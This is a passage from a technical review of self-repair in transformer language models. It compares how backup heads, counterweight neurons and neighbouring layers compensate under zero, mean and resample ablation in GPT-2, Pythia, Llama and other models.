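Ahmad and colleagues varied the replacement value for neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. They set a neuron either to the midpoint between its values on a true statement and a matched false one, or to its value on the opposite statement, and measured how later units responded. The second replacement is in effect resample ablation with a matched donor. Most of the later units they tested responded linearly between the neuron's two natural values, and 52 of the 81 units moved against the change.

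If the response is linear, a matched donor should produce twice the response of the midpoint. The neuron also moves twice as far from its clean value, so the proportion repaired would stay the same. The methods should therefore differ little as long as the replacement lies between the two natural values. This doesn't apply to zero ablation of these neurons, because zero often lies far outside that range, where the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues work out where the standard replacements fall on their scale, but they do not directly compare the measured responses under zero, mean and resample ablation.

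Gupta and colleagues give the most complete breakdown of where repair comes from. When they zeroed ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the difference between the two names. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that had been suppressing the retrieved name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from all other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from the final normalisation. The same calculation would work for any replacement, but they applied it only to heads they had zeroed or damaged by rounding the weights.

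Comparing results across studies is a poor substitute for a direct comparison. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three name-copying heads with averages, and the difference between the two names' logits fell by 5%. Gong and colleagues set the same heads' outputs to zero, and it fell by 11%. The larger drop could mean that compensation is slightly weaker with zeros, but the studies also used different prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences from 15 templates, with an average difference of 3.56 in the clean run, while Gong and colleagues built theirs mainly from one template and started from 2.57. The averages may also preserve part of what the heads contribute, leaving less to repair.

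Comparisons between different models are even less reliable. Gupta and colleagues zeroed enough heads in each Pythia model to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits (about 110%), while the largest, with 12 billion, restored about 0.12 (about 24%). The task, training data and ablation method were the same for every model. A gap of that size between a resampling study of one model and a zero-ablation study of another could therefore be due entirely to the difference between the models.

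## Is compensation a response to what was removed, or to any disturbance?

If unusual activations cause compensation, removing different parts of the network should cause about the same amount of it, as long as the disturbances are equally strong. But if the compensating components respond to the loss of a particular signal, they should change little when a researcher removes something unrelated. The best place to test this is the circuit where backup heads were first found, because researchers know which heads normally do the task there and which ones compensate.

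### The indirect object identification circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced how it predicts "Mary" in the earlier sentence about Mary and John, and found 26 heads that account for most of this behavior. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), carry this information to the final position and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads, in the tenth and eleventh layers, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

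On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues fed names directly into the part of each head that determines what it writes. The name they fed in was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits.

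Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers at once with the template averages described earlier. They were surprised that the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads with the largest direct influence on the margin after the removal, and called the top eight backup name movers. In the clean run, four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two mostly copy "John", the wrong answer. They did not test whether these heads would respond to the removal of other heads.

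### How the work moves to other heads

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal using zeros instead of averages and recorded how much each group of heads directly contributed to the margin.

| | Clean run | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin between the two names | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

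The eight backups' contribution roughly triples, but this increase is only about half of the repair, since the other 133 heads together change by slightly more. Some of that change may come from heads that oppose the right name in the clean run and oppose it less after the ablation. Evidence about the backups therefore covers only about half of the compensation in this circuit.

Gong and colleagues also removed the two groups separately and together. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28 and removing the backups lowers it by 0.30, but removing both lowers it by 1.30. That is nearly twice 0.67, the sum of the effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time.

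To test whether the backups' response affects the output, they zeroed the name movers and held the eight backups at their clean outputs, which kept the backups from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably made up for part of this loss too.

The comparison sets make the result less clear. Holding eight random heads at their clean outputs lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, but the standard deviation was 0.37, so some random sets lowered it as much as the backups did. Holding eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method, none of them documented backups, lowered it by 1.36. The backups do some of the repair, but other heads also change in ways that help preserve the margin.

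### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

The growth score used in earlier sections comes from conditional co-ablation, the method Gong and colleagues developed to identify backups without using a list of them. It compares the effect of removing a head before and after the name movers are gone. Write z(A) for the logits when the heads in A are ablated, S for the three name movers, u for the candidate and ∅ for no ablation. The score is

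growth(u) = E[z(S) − z(S + u)] − E[z(∅) − z(u)],

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its clean-run probability, averaged over prompts. A change that raises all logits equally therefore counts as zero.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Removing a head from the intact model lowers one logit by 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.01. With the name movers gone, removing the same head lowers that logit by 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.09. The head's growth is the difference, 0.08.

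Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model makes the score much better at separating documented backups from other heads. With the subtraction, a documented backup scored above another head in 94.1% of pairs (an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance). Using only the effect after the name movers were removed gave 75.8%, because heads that were important all along also score highly on that measure. Using only the effect in the intact model gave 60.3%.

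All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, so a score that simply favoured late heads would look successful. When Gong and colleagues compared the backups only with other heads in those layers, the figure was still 90.9%. The ranking is less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are documented backups. The other four may also be backups, since the documented list may be incomplete.

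### Removing the wrong heads

The same score can test the disturbance account. Gong and colleagues removed other groups of heads and checked whether the documented backups still scored highest.

| Heads removed | Fall in margin | Backup scores above another head |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 94.1% |
| Random heads with similar damage | 0.30 | 42.6% |
| Random heads | −0.15 | 49.2% |
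| Other heads in the same layers | 0.09 | 53.6% |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 68.8% |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 35.9% |

Induction heads help detect the repeated name. Removing them does almost five times as much damage as removing the name movers, but the backups then rank below other heads more often than above them. Removing the S-inhibition heads comes closest to reproducing the effect, perhaps because they control where the name movers attend.

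In a stricter version, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most like the name movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in all the logits (measured by E), and average layer. They then tested these sets on new prompts. After removing them, the backups scored above other heads in about 40% of pairs on average, compared with about 94% after removing the name movers.

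Removing unrelated heads along with the name movers also made the backups harder to find. The figure fell to 92% with one extra head and 74% with four, while removing just a single name mover gave 94%. If compensation depended on the strength of the disturbance, the larger removals should have made the backups at least as easy to find.

This evidence is weakened by matching on the change in the output, which Gong and colleagues measured after the rest of the network had responded. The name movers directly supply 2.52 of the margin, but removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28 because other heads compensate. A random set whose removal also lowers it by 0.28 may have contributed little more than that. Removing the name movers is therefore probably a larger disturbance inside the network than removing a matched set. Removing the induction heads does much more damage, which partly addresses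 this objection, but a better control would match the change in the residual stream.

The other gap is that the test ranks the eight backups against all other heads. A figure of 40% means that these eight do not stand out, but other heads may still have compensated, since each removal might provoke a response from a different group. The experiment therefore shows that these backups' response depends on what is removed, but not that the network responds only to specific losses.

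Gong and colleagues use zero ablation by default throughout. The 94.1% figure for the name movers holds up under mean, resample and Gaussian replacement of the scored heads, and when the normalisation factors are frozen. They report no such variations for the matched sets, the shift of work to the backups, or the test that held the backups at their clean outputs.

### Partial removal

In one experiment, Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps instead of zeroing them outright, and measured the size of the backups' outputs relative to the clean run.

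| Share of name movers' output removed | Margin | Backups' output size | Random heads' output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 1.003 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 1.006 |

The backups' outputs grow by nearly the same amount at each step, so removing a quarter of the name mover's output produces about a quarter of the full response. A name mover at 75% of its usual strength is much less unusual than one that outputs zeros, and may well be within the head's ordinary variation. If the backups were reacting to how unusual their input is, they should barely respond to this mild change and respond sharply to complete removal. The steady growth suggests that the same mechanism operates at every strength, though Gong and colleagues did not check how often real prompts produce the scaled-down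 values.

### What the backups respond to

The backup heads might read the name mover heads' output directly. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, a signal marks the task as complete, and that signal could be the name itself.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in the Pythia models with a path cut. A full ablation zeroes the output of the heads that retrieve the right name, so no later component receives it. A path cut removes that output only from the input of selected later heads. If the backup heads respond to the name's absence from their own input, the cut should affect them in the same way as the full ablation.

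After full ablation, the backup heads increased their direct contribution on average, but after the path cut their contribution barely changed or fell slightly. However, the path cut alone was enough to weaken suppression by the heads that normally suppress a name once it has been retrieved.

Gupta and colleagues identify backups by their positive response to full ablation, so this response is partly a result of how they were selected. The near-zero response to the path cut is more informative.

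The backups hardly respond to the cut, even though it changes their own input and creates a combination of activations that may never occur on real text, because the backup head is missing a signal that its neighbours have received. This counts against the idea that any strange input will set off a backup.

The result also counts against the simplest version of the view that compensation is a response to what was removed. Gupta and colleagues take it as consistent with backups responding to changes in the wider computation. For example, intermediate heads or MLP layers might read the retrieved name and write something that suppresses the backups. A full ablation would change what these components write, but a path cut would not. However, a more general disturbance that spread through many components would produce the same difference. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cutting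 the paths through particular intermediate components.

An experiment by Rushing and Nanda fits the idea of an intermediate signal. In the name task, they gave the backup heads the earlier residual stream that the name movers receive, and the backups began to copy names. That stream already contains whatever triggers name copying, so something written to it between the name movers and the backups must normally prevent the backups from responding. However, the intervention amounts to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between, a far larger disturbance than removing three heads.

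Rushing and Nanda also report that the backups sometimes copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. This matters for the suspicion about artifacts because, although ablating the name movers may put the backups in an unusual situation, the behaviour that follows also occurs without ablation.

Some heads do seem to respond directly to a signal like their own. Rushing and Nanda multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the stream that the same head reads. The more they added, the further the head's direct effect fell. Other heads became stronger instead. So the path-cut result may not hold for every kind of head that can compensate.

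#### Blocking the response in six models

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response protects the prediction. They ablated enough retrieval heads in each Pythia model to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then held the responding heads at their clean outputs. Holding them there increased the damage in all six models, by 0.10 to 0.84 logits.

The extra damage was not proportional to the visible response. In the largest model, the remaining attention heads outside the suppressing group had a net change of only 0.07 logits, but blocking the selected backups caused 0.30 logits of extra damage. The net figure includes heads that changed in the opposite direction, and blocking a head can affect components after it. Individual responses can therefore matter even when their total is small. These were also zero ablations, on the same naming task as the GPT-2 experiments.

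### Damping of random disturbances

A network could also reduce the effect of an ablation in a more general way. If later layers cancelled 60% of any change to the residual stream, the head in Rushing and Nanda's original example would show the same 0.3 of self-repair, even though no component had taken over its job. Changes caused by ablating any other head, or by adding random noise, would shrink by the same proportion.

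*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) suggested that trained models have some general robustness of this kind. Janiak and colleagues recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, for pairs of prompts. They replaced the first prompt's activation with a mixture of the two activations, shifted the mixture towards the second prompt in 50 steps, and measured how much the final output changed.

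For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off near the second prompt. For prompts that differed only in "mist" versus "dust", the output changed almost evenly throughout. Janiak and colleagues interpreted the flat parts as stable regions, where small changes to the activations make little difference to the output.

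Models with random weights showed no such flat regions. The jumps became sharper with training and in larger models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Janiak and colleagues saw similar patterns in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Since the flat regions develop during ordinary training, a model can tolerate some disturbance without being trained with ablated components.

Later work found that the tolerance depends slightly on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the network passed a threshold, and compared directions that represent a recognisable concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions.

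They summarise the result with an exponent p. If p is 2, the model treats a mixture like either of its parts once their different sensitivities are taken into account. A larger p means that the mixture must be bigger to have the same effect. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p).

For concept directions, the median p was 2.30, which gives a factor of about 1.05. For random directions, p was about 2, which gives a factor of 1. The concept result held in six models, this time including a Gemma model. So meaningful directions have an advantage of only about 5% over their mixtures in these networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect the true advantage is larger, since their directions are imperfect estimates of what the model uses. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4.

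They interpret the pattern as a sign of error correction, in which the network suppresses noise while preserving real signals. They also consider that the flat regions could be a form of learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or that later layers could be moving unnatural activations back towards natural ones. A network that did the latter would partly undo many ablations simply because they are unnatural, which is close to the suspicion about ablation.

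#### How damping differs from a substitute

Damping makes a disturbance smaller, while a substitute has to supply the missing information. Suppose a researcher replaces the name movers' outputs with ones that promote "Anna". Later layers could damp this by weakening the signal for "Anna", but this alone would not restore the signal for "Mary". Some component would have to get "Mary" from elsewhere, which the backups can do. Gong and colleagues found that in the intact model, the backups already direct 19% of their attention at the final position to the right name, compared with 3% for other heads.

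The partial removal experiment also gives the opposite of what damping predicts. Removing the first quarter of the name movers' output lowered the margin by 0.081, and removing the last quarter lowered it by only 0.041. In a stable region, the first small change should do the least damage.

The position of the heads also matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that flat regions are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement, and they introduced their disturbances near the start of the network. The name movers are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, which leaves few layers for gradual damping, yet compensation for them is strong.

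Damping could still contribute to the repair, particularly to the half that comes from heads other than the eight backups. A direct test would leave the name movers in place, add a random vector about as large as the change their removal causes, and record whether the backups respond. Gong and colleagues' controls do not include this test.

The random vector would need to be chosen carefully. Plain random noise may be too weak a control, because it tends to affect the output less than an equally large change with the structure of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy affected the output more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance. Lee and Heimersheim then found that the copies' errors were not unusually harmful compared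 with more realistic disturbances. Even along a single direction, the size of a change doesn't fully determine its effect. The 2024 paper also cites a result by Lindsey that removing a feature did significantly more damage than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same amount.

### What one circuit can establish

A documented list of backup heads exists only for this task in GPT-2 small. Testing a method against that list is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads for their influence on the output after the name movers were removed. A method that looks for heads whose influence grows after the same removal therefore has a built-in advantage.

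Gong and colleagues addressed this by compiling a second list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little to the output. Three of the five heads chosen were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation ranked these five above other heads in 98.3% of pairs, so the circularity does not explain the method's success. The result changed little with two other sentence templates (93% and 92%).

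Their evidence from beyond this circuit is weaker. They removed four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, each with three types of prompt, and compared every remaining head's growth with the damage caused by preventing it from responding. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed four induction heads and then the ten heads with the highest growth. In all eight, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But choosing heads by a gradient-based score computed without the damaged model worked about as well on average, so the result is not strong evidence for backup heads that become important only after others are removed.

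*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that explaining a model on a narrow set of prompt formats limits what researchers learn about the full model. This applies to redundancy. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and more likely to produce parts that look redundant on a narrow range of text. For example, two heads may do the same thing in sentences about Mary and John but different things in other text.

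The indirect object identification task makes substitution unusually easy. After the name movers are ablated, "Mary" is still in the prompt, so any later head that can attend to the name and copy it can supply the answer. A component that recalls a fact from the model's weights may have no such replacement. For the factual prompts in the Hydra effect study, much of the late compensation came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less than they normally do, which doesn't require a second source for the answer.

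## Is the compensation already at work before anything is ablated?

A later component may contribute more after an ablation because the ablation switches it on. Or it may have been counteracting the ablated component all along, offsetting more of its signal on ordinary text when that signal is strong and less when it is weak. The ablation would then only weaken the signal, and the later component would respond as it does to any weak signal. Ahmad and colleagues argue for this second explanation. If they are right, researchers could measure compensation within the intact model's normal range, without inserting values that never occur there.

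Researchers cannot tell from a single ablation whether a component switches on below some threshold or responds in proportion, because both kinds of component may give the same result at one replacement value. They have to try several values.

### A scale for replacement values

Ahmad and colleagues call the position of a replacement value v on the scale introduced earlier its dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

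As before, m is the midpoint between the unit's values on two matched inputs, and Δ is the difference between those values. The clean value therefore has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the value on the other input has a dose of −1. The table applies this scale to the head from earlier, which outputs 6 on half of all inputs and 2 on the rest.

| Value in the head's place | Dose if the clean output is 6 | Dose if the clean output is 2 |
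|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation has opposite effects on the two kinds of input. Where the head outputs 6, setting the output to zero moves it past 2, the value for the opposite kind of input. Where the head outputs 2, setting it to zero moves it even further from 6, which exaggerates the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

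Mean ablation falls at the midpoint on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of both kinds of input. If three quarters of the set is of the same kind as the test input, the average dose is +0.5. Doses for individual pairs can be much further from the midpoint, because the formula divides by the difference between the unit's two values, which is sometimes tiny. In the true-or-false task described below, some mean ablations had doses as large as 5.1.

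Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose of mean ablation for two of the name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit. The median dose was almost exactly 0 for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of the prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Mean ablation can therefore be moderate on most prompts and extreme on many others.

When resample ablation uses matched donors, about half the donors have the same answer and give a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing. The rest have the opposite answer and give a dose near −1. An even split between exactly +1 and −1 would have a variance of 1, but the measured variance was between 1.35 and 2.48, which means many doses fell outside the range from −1 to +1. For donors from general text, Ahmad and colleagues derive the expected dose from the formula instead of reporting a measured distribution.

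### The straight-line law

The main experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model read a factual statement and answered "True" or "False". Ahmad and colleagues made a false partner for each true statement by replacing its final fact with another of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

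In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They then looked for later units that respond to the core and chose those whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Most were MLP neurons, and the others were directions in the output of an attention head or MLP layer.

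To measure a later unit's contribution, they set the core to a chosen dose. With the core at that dose, they replaced the later unit's value with the value it takes on the partner statement and recorded the fall in preference for the right answer as the unit's contribution, E. E includes effects that pass through components after the unit, so it is not the direct effect used in the self-repair formula.

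The proposed law is that, between the core's two natural values,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight, and they call a unit with a positive slope a relay.

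A neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong" is a clear counterweight. Its contributions on the true and false statements, added together, lowered the preference for the right answer by 2.1 in the clean run and raised it by 1.1 when the core was set to its opposite value. In a sample of 50 pairs, the neuron restored 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones.

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

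Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% of the variance in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Qwen and Llama. The typical error was 9% of the range of the unit's contribution. Each line needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average.

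#### Evidence from the weights and from base models

The slopes are also related to the models' weights. A later unit's slope tended to be steeper when the directions it reads from more closely matched the direction a core neuron writes in, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the slopes reflect connections learned in training rather than the experiment itself. However, the match in the weights doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the clean run about as well as it predicts the slope.

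The same main units also responded in the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They restored 11% to 27% of the lost preference in base Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, compared with 6% to 11% in the instruction-trained versions. McGrath and colleagues reported roughly 70% for middle layers, so the selected counterweights may be only a small part of self-repair.

#### The indirect object identification circuit

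Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the circuit where Wang and colleagues had found backup heads. They took 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and shifted the outputs of two of the three name movers towards their values on the partner sentence. Ten of the circuit's other heads are late enough in the model to respond.

Seven of the ten heads followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Five were backup heads. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that suppresses names. The next steepest was −0.13, and the shallowest was about −0.02. Twelve heads that the intervention should not affect had no reliable slopes.

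Later heads had steeper slopes when the weights they use to determine where they attend better matched what the name movers write (rank correlation 0.82). The weights for their other inputs showed no such relationship. Weakening the name movers may therefore change where later heads attend, though ten heads are a small sample.

Another name-suppressing head, in the last layer, had a clearly curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was reacting to the name movers mainly through the head with the steepest slope. When they also held that steepest-slope head at its opposite-name output, the last-layer head's curve nearly disappeared and its slope became almost four times steeper. One compensating head can therefore hide another's response, so a curve measured in the full network does not prove that the head itself has a threshold.

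### How strong is the evidence for a straight line?

The responses are nearly straight. Ahmad and colleagues found that joining neighbouring measurements predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with about a quarter of the squared error of their line, and a quadratic curve did better still. The curvature was small, and allowing for it changed the slopes very little. They therefore present the line as a good approximation between the natural values, without ruling out other smooth curves.

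The design also cannot detect some kinds of curvature. When the core moves on one statement, it moves by the same amount in the opposite direction on the partner, and the later unit's value on the partner replaces its value on the first statement. Any part of the unit's response that is the same on both sides of the midpoint therefore cancels.

The two-valued network shows what this can hide. Its later unit adds max(0, 3 − h) to the logit when the head outputs h, so its response bends sharply at h = 3. The table gives this unit's contribution, measured by the same procedure on an input where the head outputs 6.

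| Dose | Head on the input and its partner | Later unit on the input and its partner | Contribution | Straight line through +1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 and 2 | 0 and 1 | −1 | −1 |
| +½ | 5 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 3 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 0 | +1 | +1 |

A straight line fits the bent unit exactly at the three doses used for fitting, but at the other two doses it misses by 0.5, a quarter of the unit's range. The typical error in the real models was only 9%, so most of the tested units are unlikely to have a threshold this sharp between their natural values. The test could still have missed milder bends.

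#### Beyond the natural range

Past a dose of −1, only ten of the 68 units with reliable slopes stayed on their straight line. The table shows one neuron in Qwen, on true statements, as Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core further from its clean value.

| Dose | Neuron's contribution | Change from the clean run, per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (clean run) | −2.86 | |
| −1 | −0.50 | 1.18 |
| −3 | +2.93 | 1.45 |
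| −5 | +3.95 | 1.14 |
| −7 | +4.08 | 0.87 |

The response steepens and then levels off, barely changing between −5 and −7. If an ablation moves the core this far out, the amount of compensation relative to the disturbance depends on exactly where the core lands. The dose of zero ablation varies with the unit and the pair of inputs, so there is no general rule for whether it makes compensation look larger or smaller.

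Zero ablation also differs from these experiments in that it sets the core to the same value on both statements, so the later unit no longer receives information from the core about which one is true. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if responses are linear, any replacement that does not depend on whether the statement is true can remove the part of a unit's contribution that depends on the core's true-or-false signal, but cannot reverse it. The reversals seen at large doses therefore do not directly predict the effect of zero ablation.

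The evidence also comes mainly from one task, in which the answer is read from a single token. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays comes from units that researchers picked for their connection to words about truth, and Ahmad and colleagues caution that it is specific to that selection. Other later units might be mostly relays or might not respond at all.

### When would the ablation method matter?

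If later components respond linearly to the head's output, they make up the same percentage of the loss whatever value replaces that output. In this example, the two-valued head still adds h/2, but its later unit now adds (6 − h)/4. The results below are for an input where the head outputs 6.

| Value in the head's place | Head adds | Later unit adds | Logit | Change in direct effect | Self-repair | Share repaired |
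|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (clean run) | 3 | 0 | 3 | | | |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 (resample ablation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 50% |

Self-repair in logits varies by a factor of three only because the ablations remove different amounts. When the head's contribution falls by 1, the later unit's rises by 0.5. In general, if the head adds c·h and the later components together add a − b·h, they repair a fraction b/c of the drop in the head's contribution under every ablation that changes the head's output. With the original bent unit, that fraction was 100% under zero ablation, 50% with a donor at 2 and 0% under mean ablation.

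This suggests a test. On one prompt, a researcher could replace a component's output with several values, including zero, the mean and many donor outputs, and plot the change in later components' contributions against the change in the component's own direct effect. If the points lie on a straight line through the origin, the ablation method affects only the amount of repair. If they lie on the line within the component's natural range but depart from it when the substituted value is near zero, the gap shows how much repair zero ablation adds or hides. The researcher should first subtract the repair due to the final normalisation, because that rescaling is not linear.

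The partial-removal experiment described earlier provides part of such a plot. As Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers in GPT-2 small down to zero, the backup heads' outputs grew in nearly equal steps. The response of those heads doesn't appear to bend sharply before zero.

#### Outputs with many dimensions

The argument is exact only if the component outputs a single number, as a neuron does. An attention head outputs a vector, and its zero, mean and donor replacements usually don't lie along one line. Later components may respond to changes in some directions but not others.

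Suppose a head's average output adds 1 to the logit, and its deviation from the average on this prompt adds another 1. A later layer cancels half of the average part and ignores the deviation. Zero ablation removes both parts, which directly lowers the logit by 2, but it also removes the cancellation, which restores 0.5, so 25% of the drop is repaired. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which lowers the logit by 1, and nothing is repaired. The percentage repaired depends on the ablation method even though the later layer's response is linear.

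Ahmad and colleagues also point out that in tasks with more than two possible answers, the dose would differ for each later unit, because each reads the core along its own direction. A researcher comparing ablations of whole heads would therefore need to vary the direction of the replacement as well as its size.

### Do neighbouring layers cancel each other in normal runs?

Later layers cancel some of what earlier layers add in ordinary runs, and this extends well beyond the units in the true-or-false task. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what every other layer adds. It treats an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one layer, and uses about 100,000 tokens of text with nothing ablated.

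The vectors written by neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, and some pairs reached −0.4. If the two vectors are equally long, −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The cancelling was strongest in the first two thirds of each model.

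Chance can't easily explain this. When Patrawala and colleagues compared neighbouring layers' outputs on different tokens in a Llama model, the similarities averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, had started to appear by 21%, and then spread to more layers.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the absence, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both include it. This contrasts with the earlier idea that dropout encourages backups. A network trained with dropout might learn both to replace missing outputs and to avoid relying on the next layer to cancel part of each one, but nobody has tested this.

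#### Scaling and removing a layer's output

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by scaling the first layer's output in the residual stream that the second layer reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled it from zero to twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition to this output increased almost linearly with the output's size. At far larger sizes the correction levelled off, much as responses in the true-or-false task did outside the natural range.

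Removing the output completely often changed the sign of the next layer's contribution, so that it pointed partly in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the earlier layers. This result alone doesn't show that the next layer switched on a backup, because a fixed rule could also produce it. For example, suppose the next layer always adds 0.1 in some direction and subtracts 0.3 times whatever the first layer wrote there. The next layer then adds −0.2 when the first layer writes 1, and +0.1 when it writes nothing.

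Setting a whole layer's output to zero is also the kind of intervention this report questions. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the most extreme settings put the model in states that do not appear in normal use or training, and that the change of sign may come from self-repair unrelated to the correction they discovered. The negative similarities avoid this problem because they come from unmodified runs. They show that cancelling is normal, but not how a layer behaves when there is nothing to cancel.

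Cosine similarity also doesn't measure effects on the logits. Two layers can cancel each other in directions that barely affect the next-token logits. Removing one would then change the residual stream without producing self-repair as the usual formula measures it.

#### Selective correction

The correction varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how small changes to a layer's input alter its output. They looked at the fifty directions with the largest shares of the previous layer's contribution, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, many of these directions had a response near −1, the value at which the second layer completely cancels a small change. Another group had a response near +0.5, which means the second layer reinforces the change. Where neighbouring layers did not oppose each other, most responses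 were near zero.

These results show that the problem with vectors can matter in practice. Two replacements for a layer's output could differ from the original by the same amount, one mostly in cancelled directions and the other mostly in reinforced ones. The first would look heavily repaired, while the second would cause further damage downstream.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and that the next layer removes the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", one layer might write signals for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this. If they are right, much of the cancelling is ordinary computation that an ablation interrupts, rather than a response to damage.

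### Recovery from damaged text

Models can also recover when their input is damaged rather than their internal activations. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Their main model still gave the right answer about half the time when 40% of the numbers were missing or wrong. Every activation in such a run comes from the same input, so recovery does not depend on combining activations from two runs.

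This is only a loose parallel to self-repair, because the remaining numbers often still determine the pattern. The model may therefore succeed through passive redundancy, without any component changing its behaviour to compensate. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted inputs as related to, but distinct from, recovery from internal ablation.

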